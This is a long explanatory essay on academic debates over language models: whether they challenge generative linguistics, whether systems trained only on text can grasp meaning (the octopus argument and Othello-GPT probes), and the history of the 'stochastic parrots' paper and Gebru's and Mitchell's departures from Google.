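- **Explanatory adequacy:** A learner could arrive at it from the speech that children hear.

He conceded that language models are ahead on the first. This is partly because linguists rarely spell out their theories in full. If nothing restricts Merge, it can join *Alice* and *Bill* and then add *scolds*, which doesn't give an English sentence. The linguist Edward Stabler fixed this problem in 1997 by giving each word features that determine what it can combine with. Chesi complains that most generative and computational linguists ignored the work.

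Chesi also thinks that mainstream Minimalism builds sentences in the wrong order. A Minimalist derivation of *Alice scolds Bill* joins *scolds* and *Bill* first and adds *Alice* last, whereas a speaker begins with *Alice*. In *I saw a dog that bit a cat that ran away*, the first part sent for pronunciation is *that ran away*. Chomsky usually replies that these steps belong to competence and do not happen in real time. Chesi answers that Minimalists already care about how many steps a derivation takes, so they cannot treat the order of the steps as outside their theory.

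The grammars, though, seem to have the advantage on size. A Python program of under 300 bytes can encode the steps that build *Alice scolds Bill*, while GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. But the grammars cover far fewer sentences, and most of a large model's parameters probably store facts about the world. A fair contest would compare the part of a model that handles syntax with a full Minimalist grammar on the same sentences. Chesi proposed the rules for such a contest, but nobody had held it.

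He continued to defend the poverty of the stimulus argument. He reported that GPT models still accepted or rejected at random the Italian equivalent of *Which problem must the student describe it?*, which has a pronoun where the gap should be. The winner of the first BabyLM challenge went through the 10 million words of training text 4,000 times, which no child does. He also distrusted conclusions from chat models, because companies do not disclose the examples they use in the final stages of training. If these included linguists' published collections of good and bad sentences, a correct answer from ChatGPT would not show that grammar is learnable from ordinary text.

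### Twelve replies

The *Italian Journal of Linguistics* printed twelve replies alongside Chesi's article, most of them from linguists who thought he had conceded too much. Onea, Kobayashi and Wurmbrand (2025) answered the question in his title with their own title, *No*. They consider very large models useful tools that cannot be compared with linguistic theories, and they point to generative grammar's achievements. Ramchand (2025), in *Is it the end of Generative linguistics as we know it?*, argued that the models had not fatally undermined any core belief of generative grammar and were not a rival theory that should replace it. She had already said the same on her blog in *LLMs, Generative Grammar and Why we need Theory more than Ever* (2024).

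Chesi had held up Stabler's formal work as an example, but Stabler (2025), in *Rejecting a pessimistic assessment and instrumentalist prescription for linguistic theory*, argued that linguists agree on far more than their disputes about grand programmes suggest, and that disagreement among leading figures is not a sign of failure. This is a better reply to Chesi's story about the 2013 meeting than to his demand for a common test, because linguists who agree on so much should be able to write it down as one grammar and score it. Wiltschko (2025), in *Generative Interactions*, thought Chesi's picture of the field was too narrow, and described work on language variation, conversation and acquisition that also grew out of generative ideas.

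Ginsburg objected, in Chesi's summary, that a model may reproduce what people say and still describe language at the wrong level to explain the human ability. Haspelmath, writing from outside the generative camp in *Some remarks on goals and achievements of theoretical linguistics* (2025), expected linguists to keep comparing languages because people will always find their diversity interesting, but doubted that Chomskyan linguistics would continue as before. He valued its mid-level generalizations but found its claims about innate knowledge unsupported. Hao attributed the field's troubles to its limited social ambitions, not to a lack of rigour.

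In his final reply, *A conclusive remark on linguistic theorizing and language modeling* (2025), Chesi called his more extreme statements mild provocations. He agreed with most of the replies that the models do not refute generative grammar, and he thought they even supported some of its ideas. But he defended one version of Piantadosi's claim. Generative linguists distinguish an adult's grammar from the inborn device that lets a child acquire it. Chesi argued that a trained model corresponds to the adult's grammar, and the untrained network, with its design and training method, corresponds to the device. On his account, critics who complain that nobody can read a trained model should examine the network's design instead, because that is where a hypothesis about learning can be found.

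This is the most useful contribution to the exchange because it turns a quarrel over the word "theory" into a question for experiments, such as whether a network with one design learns more as children do than a network with another. Piantadosi had made a similar point, that designs of equal power in principle perform differently in practice. This approach also makes sense of the results on yes/no questions, where the rule a network learned depended on its design.

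For the 2024 BabyLM challenge, Chesi's group changed a network so that it combined words in a way that imitates a grammatical operation similar to Merge. On BLiMP, the network barely reached the baseline. Chesi was somewhat encouraged by the pattern of its errors, since on particular points of grammar it chose the same kind of sentence over 80% of the time, whether grammatical or not. A network that scores 90% on half the tests and 10% on the rest averages 50%, the same as guessing, but it has evidently learned some rule, even if not the rules of English.

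Chesi also answered Chomsky's argument that size cannot measure explanation. Chomsky compared two toy grammars with the same number of rules and symbols. One contains rules for *read the book in the library* and *read the book*. The other contains rules for *in the library the book read* and *read the book*. Only the first captures that *in the library* is optional. Chesi replied that the first grammar's two rules can be combined into one, in effect *read the book (in the library)*, while the second grammar's cannot. A program that looks for the shortest description would therefore choose the grammar that Chomsky thought explanatory. Graf, another respondent, warned that with a large enough body of text, the size of the grammar hardly matters compared with the length of the encoded text. Chesi's remedy was to score grammars on a small set of revealing sentences.

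### Model systems and real patterns

In 2026 *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints commentaries with its main articles, took up the subject, and psychologists, neuroscientists and linguists of several schools joined the discussion. Futrell and Mahowald opened their article with a story about Norm, a theoretical linguist, and Claudette, an engineer who loves the computer HAL in *2001*. At lunch in 1968, both expect his theories to help build her talking machine. By 2025 she has the machine, but his theories played no part in building it.

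Futrell and Mahowald think Norm would be wrong to ignore language models as a student of fish might ignore submarines. They also reject Piantadosi's conclusion, because without the analysis of linguistic structure nobody could ask why languages are as they are. They propose that language models are "model systems". Biologists use this term for organisms such as the fruit fly, which they study because they can breed it and alter its genes, without assuming it is just like a human. Researchers can likewise control what a network reads, change its design and switch parts of it off. Futrell and Mahowald also regard the networks as working examples of a usage-based view of language, in which grammar is a matter of degree.

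To explain how a network can have a grammar when no rule is written anywhere in it, Futrell and Mahowald borrow an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who in 1991 called a pattern real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item. For example, a picture might have 10,000 black and white dots that form vertical stripes, with 100 dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 10,000 bits. Describing the stripes takes very few, and giving the position of each wrong dot takes about 14 bits, or 1,400 in all. By this test the stripes are real, although no single dot is a stripe and some dots break the pattern.

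On this view, subject–verb agreement is a real pattern in what English speakers say, and it can also be a real pattern in a network's behaviour, even if the network contains nothing that looks like a linguist's rule. Norm and Claudette can therefore both contribute. The linguist's short description captures something true that a list of parameters would hide, and the network shows one mechanism that can produce the pattern. The idea is close to Chesi's preference for the shortest grammar, but a short description of behaviour does not settle what happens inside a speaker's head, so a generative linguist who wants to know that will find this view too lenient.

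### Twenty-five commentaries

Resnik made the most systematic objection, with a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr published in 1982. Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information. A cash register illustrates them:

- **Computational:** What problem does it solve, and why that one? The register adds prices, because the total should not depend on the order in which the customer puts the goods on the counter.
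- **Algorithmic:** How does it represent the numbers, and what steps does it follow? It might add decimal digits from right to left, or work in binary.
- **Implementational:** What carries out the steps? Gears, transistors and a shopkeeper's brain can all do it.

Two systems can match at one level of analysis and differ at another. Resnik used these levels to assess the claim that language models are models of human language. He judged the claim clearly false at the level of implementation, poorly motivated at the level of algorithms and problematic at the computational level. He would keep language models as tools, but thinks that calling them cognitive models adds to the hype around them.

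The verdict on implementation is hard to dispute, given what Kodner's team had said about brains and training methods. The algorithmic level is more debatable, because experiments have found some similar patterns in people and networks, but also differences such as perfect recall. The computational level matters most to generative grammar. A language model's task is to predict the next word, so Resnik's opponents have to show either that people also solve that problem or that solving it requires much of what people know. Chesi, who used the same scheme, thought the two sides often talked past each other because Minimalists look for simplicity at the computational level and network researchers look for it at the algorithmic level.

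Bolhuis and his co-authors were the harshest critics, calling the models "useless for linguistics". Others objected mainly to the choice of models. De Heer Kloots, Boersma and Zuidema, in *Linguists should learn to love speech-based deep learning models*, pointed out that much of human language never appears in written text, and recommended networks that learn from sound. Another commentary argued that the contrast between two extremes was false because it treated the syntax of a few well-documented written languages as the whole of linguistics.

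Some commentators wanted Futrell and Mahowald to go further. Chomsky has long held that people's ability to say new things that fit the situation is a mystery that science may never solve. One group of commentators argued that language models are the first workable scientific models of this ability, and that researchers should now try to find the mechanism. Lupyan, who takes the models' command of language as settled, was also supportive.

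Futrell and Mahowald replied with another scene, in which 25 friends from across the language sciences interrupt Norm and Claudette's lunch. Besides the String Statistics Strawman, they identified a second mistake, the As Good As It Gets Assumption, which is the belief that the research of 2026 marks the limit of what language models can teach linguists. The warning is a fair reply to critics who argue from the failures of a particular model. It has less force against Resnik because his objection concerns what kind of thing a language model is, and more research on the same kind of thing would not remove it.

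### What would count as an explanation

Much of the disagreement persists because the participants want different things from a theory.

| | What counts as an explanation | What a language model is |
|---|---|---|
| Katzir, Kodner and colleagues, Milway | An account that people can understand of why languages have some patterns and not others | An engineering product that predicts |
| Piantadosi | A working system that predicts language better than its rivals, even if nobody can follow its workings | A theory |
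| Chesi | The shortest explicit theory that covers the agreed data and that a child could learn | An analogue of an adult's grammar, whose design is a hypothesis about learning |
| Futrell and Mahowald | Short descriptions of real patterns, together with mechanisms that can produce them | A model system |
| Resnik | A match with people at Marr's levels | A tool |

Piantadosi softened his position slightly. In a postscript from the summer of 2023, he agreed that every learner has some constraints, but insisted that what matters is whether they are specific to language. In the draft, he had written that the models undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language". In the version published under the same title in a volume honouring the linguist Daniel Everett, Piantadosi (2024) wrote only of "strong claims", though he kept the word "refute".

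Chesi moved furthest from his own school, though he partly retreated in his closing remark. Futrell and Mahowald count him as an ally. Stabler, Ramchand, and Onea and colleagues defended generative theory much as its supporters had before ChatGPT, and Bolhuis and his co-authors conceded nothing in 2026. There is more agreement about what to do next. Chesi's group has already built a small network that includes an explicit grammatical assumption, and he reads Onea's team as open to small-scale experiments of this kind. Futrell and Mahowald also want more work on small models.

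## Can a system trained only on text grasp meaning?

One could grant that a network has learned English grammar, and even that its design amounts to a theory of how people learn it, and still deny that it knows what any word means. The best-known argument for that position comes from Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. Researchers and journalists had begun to write that models like GPT-2 "understood" language. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, replied that a system trained only on linguistic form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

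### The octopus

Bender and Koller define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. They define meaning as the relation between forms and communicative intents, the things people want to achieve by speaking. This relation is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), in which *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent it can serve. One pair might join *Open the window!* to the wish that the listener open a particular window. They define understanding as the process of getting from *e* to *i*.

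They distinguish the speaker's intent from the conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever people use an expression. In *The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera*, the word *Napoleon* conventionally just names an emperor, so the listener has to work out that the speaker means a pose with one hand inside the coat. Intents always concern something outside language, which can be a physical object, a bank account or an imaginary world. A connection between words and something outside language is usually called grounding.

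In the thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph over an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at detecting patterns. He notices that some words occur in similar contexts, and he learns to predict how B will answer A. Since he has never seen the things A and B talk about, he could not pick a coconut out of a pile of objects.

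One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and answers A himself. He does well while A chats about her day, because such talk mostly serves to keep people company. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O replies, "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to reply to similar messages. This satisfies A only because she assumes a person wrote it and supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. O cannot connect her words to sticks or bears, so he has nothing useful to say, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

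Bender and Koller add two smaller cases. In one, a model trains on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without seeing what any of them does, and must then run one. In the other, a model trains on English text and a separate pile of unlabelled photographs, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that these tests are absurdly unfair, but think the unfairness shows what is missing from the training data.

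### The argument in steps

1. The meaning of an expression is its link to communicative intents, which concern something outside language.
2. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it.
3. A language model is a system that trains only on predicting strings, so its training data contain only form.
4. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out the links to intents.
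5. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning and does not understand language.
6. Because of this, it will fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

The first three steps are definitions. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) concludes that systems limited to form fail to understand only because of how Bender and Koller define "understanding". That conclusion overlooks step 4, which is a claim about information and could be false. Learners often infer things absent from their data. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. People's intents likewise produced the text, so a system might be able to infer those intents from it.

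Bender and Koller support step 4 with research on children. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Babies learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a visiting speaker but not from television or radio. Toddlers learned names for things from someone attending to the same object, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. This is good evidence about how children learn but weaker evidence about what any learner could get from text, since networks have learned a good deal of grammar in a way that no child does.

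Step 6 is a prediction about behaviour, but it is hard to refute. Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, and its answer was no help, but a better answer from a later model would not have proved them wrong. Michael (2020) pointed out in *To Dissect an Octopus*, a long essay on the debate, that they claim only that there is some test the system would fail. Passing any particular test can't refute that. Bender wrote in the conference's online chat that whether O could fool A wasn't really the point, and that the story was meant to show what O's input lacks.

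Michael and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers in 2022, and about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

### Meaning as a network of concepts

Piantadosi, who a few months later declared Chomsky's approach refuted, and Felix Hill of the AI company DeepMind disputed step 1 in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argued that most of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. A postage stamp is usually a small piece of gummed paper, but people would recognise a stamp made of clear glass, one larger than a house or one that exists only online. Something is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. Similarly, *f = ma* defines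 none of its three terms by itself, and few people could say what force or mass ultimately is, but the equation means something to them because it relates the three.

If this is right, text is a good source for learning meanings, because it is full of such relations. Piantadosi and Hill do not think language models capture all of human meaning. They compare a text-only model to people before chemistry, who knew a great deal about water without knowing that it was H₂O. Discovering its composition enriched a concept that already had meaning.

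Some of their examples don't count against Bender and Koller's view. They point out that *justice* and *perpetual motion machine* have no object to refer to, but Bender and Koller had tied meaning to intents, which could be about abstract or hypothetical things. The real disagreement is over whether relations inside a system can ever be enough for meaning. Bender and Koller had answered that a network's internal representations capture similarities between words, and that knowing that *coconut* resembles *mango* doesn't help anyone build a catapult.

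*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that the two sides are partly using one word, "understanding", for several abilities. Text is obviously enough for learning how words relate to each other, but not for learning to act in the world. How much of a word's meaning a learner can get from these relations also depends on the word. They convey nearly all the meaning of *and*, which a logician can state as rules of inference, such as concluding *A* from *A and B*, but less of the meaning of *lavender*.

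The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend a stronger claim than Bender and Koller's. They hold that an expression means something on a given occasion only if its user has certain intentions. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the animal and says *A bat is stuck in the window*. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, and they conclude that her intention, not the listeners' interpretation, settles what *bat* meant. In *Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses*, either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them. If a language model without intentions produces these sentences, nothing settles which reading is correct.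 Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can still gain knowledge from such output if they interpret it themselves.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case that models have no intentions is weaker. They argue mainly from the training, saying that a system whose whole task is to predict word pieces could at most have beliefs about which word pieces go together. Piantadosi and Hill had already rejected this kind of inference, because one cannot tell from the training task how a network's internal states relate to each other. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also write that a model has a single vector, or list of numbers, for the name *Muhammad*, whichever person it refers to. That is true only of the first layer of a transformer. Later layers compute a new vector from the surrounding words each time the name occurs.

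### Words with a history

Another objection is to step 3, the idea that the training data are only form. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask the reader to imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell *Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete*. A student called Luke sends a friend the same sentence. The trail means nothing, but Luke has said something false about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which was wrong, and his belief fits Gödel better than Peano. When he writes "Peano", he still refers to Peano because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to the man.

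Externalism, a view that the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, holds that what a word refers to doesn't depend only on what the speaker knows. Putnam's example was people who can't tell an elm from a beech. When such a person points to an elm and says *This is a beech*, the statement is false, so *beech* must mean beeches even for someone who can't recognise one. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that, on this view, a model doesn't need experience of apples for its word *apple* to refer to apples, but it does need to belong to the right community of speakers. They leave open whether a model can belong, and suspect that the answer depends on whether it can have a very light, implicit intention to use words as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that even borrowing a word takes a real intention. Kripke said that someone who hears the name *Napoleon* and gives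 it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, think that words can have meaning even when whatever produces them doesn't belong to a linguistic community. The words can inherit meaning through a causal link to the text they came from, as the words in a photocopy do. They apply this to a program that draws single words at random from a collection of texts. In their view, each word it prints is meaningful, but a sentence formed by accident is no more meaningful than sand dunes blown into the shape of a sentence.

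If something that picks words at random can refer to Peano, then being able to refer tells us little about understanding. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that their question differs from Bender and Koller's, which was whether a model can learn how words connect to the world. Luke's word refers to Peano whether or not Luke has learned anything true about him. Externalism therefore answers the philosophers who call the output of language models meaningless, but it doesn't answer Bender and Koller's argument about learning.

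### How much the text gives away

Michael challenges step 4 directly, starting with the Java example. GitHub is full of tests that state what a function should return for a given input. The text after `assertEquals(f(x),` is usually the result of running *f* on *x*, so predicting it well includes working out what the code does. Bender and Koller had anticipated this point, arguing that a human developer would first have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret such tests. Michael thought a good learner could notice the pattern for itself. A subtler clue is that programs almost always look up items in a list by whole numbers no larger than the list's length, which reveals something about how numbers work in Java.

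Michael also imagined the octopus coming ashore. Suppose O has worked out from the messages where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of the colours look like. O follows the cable to land, where A shows him examples of light, warm and saturated colours and their opposites. O can now pick out lavender, although nobody has ever shown it to him. Michael asks when O learned the word and answers "partly underwater, and partly on land". In the conference chat, Bender accepted that once a learner has some initial connection to the world, the patterns in language could in principle take the learner "a long ways".

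Experiments have since come close to this story. Piantadosi and Hill cite Abdou and colleagues, who found in 2021 that a model trained on text had recovered important parts of the geometry of colour, and Patel and Pavlick, who found that a few examples were enough to connect a model's colour words to real colours. The remaining claim is that some part of meaning has to come from outside the text. That part might be small, and Michael suspected that some of it could be built into the learner as a general bias.

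Michael did not think this refuted the paper. He agreed with Bender and Koller that it matters how a system arrives at its answers, and he thought an eavesdropper who can never intervene may mistake correlations for causes. That mistake would show up when a rare event, like a bear attack, became common.

Computer scientists have also studied step 4 mathematically. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) imagined an ideal learner that can ask any finite number of questions of the form "Do these two expressions have the same value here?" Program tests and true sentences such as *This cat is the cat that Mary owns* provide this kind of information. The learner succeeds if it can tell in every context which expressions have the same value.

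In a language where an expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in arithmetic, the learner always succeeds. It goes through all possible strings, shortest first, until it finds one equal to the expression. The first match for both *2+6* and *5+3* is *8*, so the learner can tell that they are equal without knowing what 8 is.

Learning meaning from text alone can fail when values depend on context, as they do with pronouns and with variables in programs. Merrill's team constructed a family of programming languages that are identical except for a secret number *M*, which may be infinite. A function in each language checks whether a number *n* is less than *M*. Suppose the learner asks about every *n* up to 1,000 and the function always gives *True*. *M* could then be 1,001 or infinite. However many questions the learner asks, it can't be sure that the function will always give *True*.

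The proof supports Bender and Koller less than the paper's title suggests. The result limits learning from any finite evidence, whether text or experience. Running the programs would not help, because each run gives only one more yes or no about one *n*. The proof also requires a learner that never makes a mistake, and Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages. They note that the problem disappears if *n* has an upper limit. With a limit of a million, a learner that halves the range with each question finds all it needs to know about *M* in about twenty questions.

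Machine translation is a more practical test. By 2018, researchers could train a translation system on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller acknowledged that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would appear to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. That may be true, but it means that even accurate translation by these systems would not have counted against their argument.

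### Maps inside networks

If text can reveal the world behind it, a network that learns from text might build some model of that world. Li and colleagues tested this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and any enemy discs a player traps in a line change colour. Working out who holds each square from a list of moves therefore requires tracking every colour change.

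The researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can move, and it received no rules and no picture of the board. After training on randomly generated games, it predicted illegal moves only 0.01% of the time. To find out whether it kept track of the board, the team trained a second small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal numbers. The probe misread 1.7% of the squares, compared with 26.2% for a probe trained on an untrained version of Othello-GPT.

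A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. The researchers therefore changed the internal numbers to those for a slightly different board, and the network's predictions changed to match. Nanda and colleagues, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), then found that the network's code for the board was simple. It records whether a disc belongs to the player to move or to the opponent, and the researchers could change a disc's recorded owner by adding or subtracting a fixed list of numbers.

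*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. The models developed similar internal features for the board. Yuan and Søgaard matched these features to the real board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, so in this case at least, connecting a model's features to what they represent could require very little outside information.

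In Othello, each list of moves leads to exactly one position. Ordinary text is a less direct record of the world because it leaves out the obvious. For example, people write about black sheep more than about white ones. But models trained on ordinary text also develop similar maps. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that language models represent the geographical coordinates of places. Gurnee and Tegmark also found representations of dates.

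The same paper also presents the opposing case, concluding that the models often react to their immediate input more than they predict, and that they lose track of changing situations. One study it cites, by Vafa and colleagues in 2024, used a transformer trained on directions for New York taxi journeys. The transformer gave almost perfect directions, but its accuracy fell to 67% when the researchers closed 1% of the streets. The map implied by its directions contained streets that don't exist. So good predictions don't guarantee a coherent map, and researchers have to test for one in each case. These failures come from models of 2023 and 2024, which are much weaker than those of 2026.

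*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) compares text models with models trained only on images. Each model represents its material as points in a space, and a simple linear transformation, which can rotate and stretch the whole space but not rearrange individual points, brings the two sets of points close together. The words *dog* and *cat* therefore have roughly the same relation to each other in a text model as pictures of dogs and cats have in an image model. The paper presents this as an answer to a "Statistician Octopus" and concludes that text contains implicit grounding. However, finding the right transformation normally takes some matched pairs of words and pictures, which provide the kind of toehold Michael described.

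These experiments have weakened step 4 by showing that the form of a text can carry far more information about what the text describes than Bender and Koller allowed. They also make it hard to maintain Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view that a network could at most have beliefs about word pieces, since changing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes its moves. They don't show that a network recovers a speaker's intent, meaning what the speaker wants to do with words about the world, which steps 1 and 2 require. Researchers have tested this much less thoroughly than whether networks represent parts of the world, such as a board position.

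### Pictures as well as words

In 2026 Bender said that models trained on images and text arguably meet her definition in an "extremely thin way". This is consistent with the 2020 paper, in which she and Koller granted that other kinds of data could teach a system meaning to the extent that the data represent people's intents. A captioned photograph links *dog* to what a dog looks like but shows little about why anyone would mention one, which may be a reason to call the link thin.

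The remark doesn't affect the reasoning from step 1 to step 5 for text-only systems, but few people now use such systems. The leading chat assistants accept pictures. Developers also train them on instructions and human ratings, and often on the results of running the code they write, which is the information missing from the Java example. Bender and Koller said in 2020 that their argument didn't cover systems trained on tasks other than predicting strings.

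It also turns a question of principle into one of degree. If pictures give a system a weak connection to meaning, then video, a robot's body or years of conversation might give it a stronger one, and the 2020 definition provides no way to measure the difference.

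## The "stochastic parrots" paper and its phrase

In the autumn of 2020, a few months after the octopus argument appeared, Bender helped write a paper about the harm that language models could do. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether such models can be too big, and took their view of meaning from the octopus paper. The phrase "stochastic parrots" is now better known than anything else in the paper.

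Two of the four listed authors came from linguistics at the University of Washington: Bender, who according to TIME does not consider herself an AI researcher, and the doctoral student Angelina McMillan-Major. The other two led an AI ethics team at Google. Timnit Gebru had trained as an electrical engineer and was known for work on racial and gender bias in face-analysis software. Margaret Mitchell, a computational linguist, appears on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether" because Google had told its employees to take their names off. On the slides for a talk also titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) credited three more Google researchers who are not listed as authors: Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

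### The warnings

The paper begins with energy and money, using figures from Emma Strubell and colleagues. They estimated in 2019 that training one transformer, including an automatic search for the best design, released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most of that came from the search. The average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. A single training run of BERT, a Google model from 2018, used about as much energy as a trans-American flight. Strubell's team also estimated that raising a standard translation score by 0.1 points cost about $150,000 in computing, which few university groups can afford. Bender and her co-authors asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by 2100, to suffer the environmental harm from English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

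The next warning is that, despite the internet's size, the people who write on it are a narrow sample, and each step in collecting training text narrows it further. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program to pick out web pages that resembled GPT-2's training text. Google's cleaned collection of web pages left out any page containing one of about 400 words, most of them about sex, and so probably lost many pages by and for gay and transgender people.

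A model trained on such text repeats its prejudices and goes out of date. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors wrote and updated articles about past police shootings, but a model trained earlier keeps the older account until someone retrains it. The paper calls this "value-lock". Testing for bias has limits because testers must know in advance which groups to ask about, and most start from the categories in American law. The paper recommends collecting only as much text as a project can afford to document.

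They also thought that chasing high scores wasted research effort. About 26% of the papers they sampled from the main NLP conferences since 2018 cited BERT, which had set records on tests of language understanding. Some of those tests contained accidental clues. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao studied one in which a program chooses the assumption that makes an argument work. BERT scored 77%, three points below untrained people, but a word such as *not* often gave the answer away. When Niven and Kao balanced such clues across right and wrong answers, BERT's score fell to chance.

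The last group of warnings is about readers mistaking fluent text for the words of someone who means them. People understand each other by working out what the speaker believes and wants, and they do the same with a page whose author they have never met. They cannot easily stop when the author is a program. According to the paper, readers therefore supply the coherence they find in the program's text. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language from its training data according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". *Stochastic* means random, but with some outcomes more probable than others.

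The paper lists harms that language models could cause. Models could write slurs and stereotypes that people would post online and developers would then collect as training text for the next model. Extremists could use models to fill a recruiting forum with posts from invented sympathisers, and Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse had already got GPT-3 to write as a conspiracy theorist. Readers could miss errors in a translation because it was fluent. Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Models could also leak personal details from their training text, and larger models were more likely to do so.

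The authors wanted developers to imagine how a project might fail before starting it. They also asked whether companies could mark synthetic text so that others could detect it, but they did not call for a ban. They were strictest about programs that imitate people, which they called "a bright line in ethical AI development".

### How Gebru and Mitchell left Google

Gebru lost her job at Google before the paper came out. In November 2020 a manager told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru says she offered to remove her own name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and what their objections were, and said she would otherwise agree on a leaving date. On 2 December, while she was on holiday, Google wrote that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. It also objected to an email in which she had criticized the company's treatment of women and minorities.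 Gebru says that she never resigned and that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave staff a different account. He wrote that the authors had allowed one day for an internal review that required two weeks, and that the paper ignored newer research on efficient models and on reducing bias. He said that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met her conditions, and that the company had respected her decision. Neither side disputes that Google objected to the paper or that Gebru set conditions.

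The published paper allows a partial check on Dean's criticism, though the authors may have revised it after Google's reviewers read it. It discusses ways to save energy, including tools for measuring consumption and a workshop on efficient models. It covers techniques for reducing bias much more briefly, and its authors doubt that anyone could test for every kind of bias.

Mitchell then used an automated script to search her work correspondence for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview with Bender by four education researchers,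 repeats press reports that alarm at the paper led Google to fire both women, though Google gave other reasons.

### From image to slogan

The phrase had forerunners in an essay by the philosopher Regina Rini and in an email by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote of "randomized parrots". Bender and her co-authors gave the image its lasting form and applied it to language models. In the October 2024 interview, Bender said they had wanted to make vivid that such programs handle only the form of language. She regretted the noun, because real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives. She thinks the verb *to parrot*, meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the phrase. When an interviewer objected that the programs produce new sentences, she answered that *stochastic* accounts for this, since they parrot things back but not word for word.

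She also recalled that the authors felt they were "on thin ice" with this part of the paper. In late 2020 most people used language models as components, for instance to help a speech recogniser choose between two likely transcriptions, where the words still came from a human speaker. Only a few used them to generate text from a prompt alone, which ChatGPT made the normal use two years later.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, adopted the phrase in a 2022 tweet: "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, reads the tweet as an attempt to defuse a description that undermined his company's claims. The following March, the four authors distanced themselves from an open letter that cited their paper while calling for a pause in training powerful AI systems. They objected that the letter focused on imagined digital minds when the harm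 came from companies' present practices.

By then the phrase had outgrown the paper. Bender's list of press coverage, *Media*, includes an Italian interview from March 2023 whose headline calls ChatGPT "soltanto un pappagallo" (only a parrot). Another of her pages, *Stochastic Parrots*, lists a *New Yorker* cartoon feature that asks whether the artist's toddler is a stochastic parrot. The American Dialect Society chose *stochastic parrot* as its AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of *ChatGPT* and *LLM*. In 2025 the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* set Bender against Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who led a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4.

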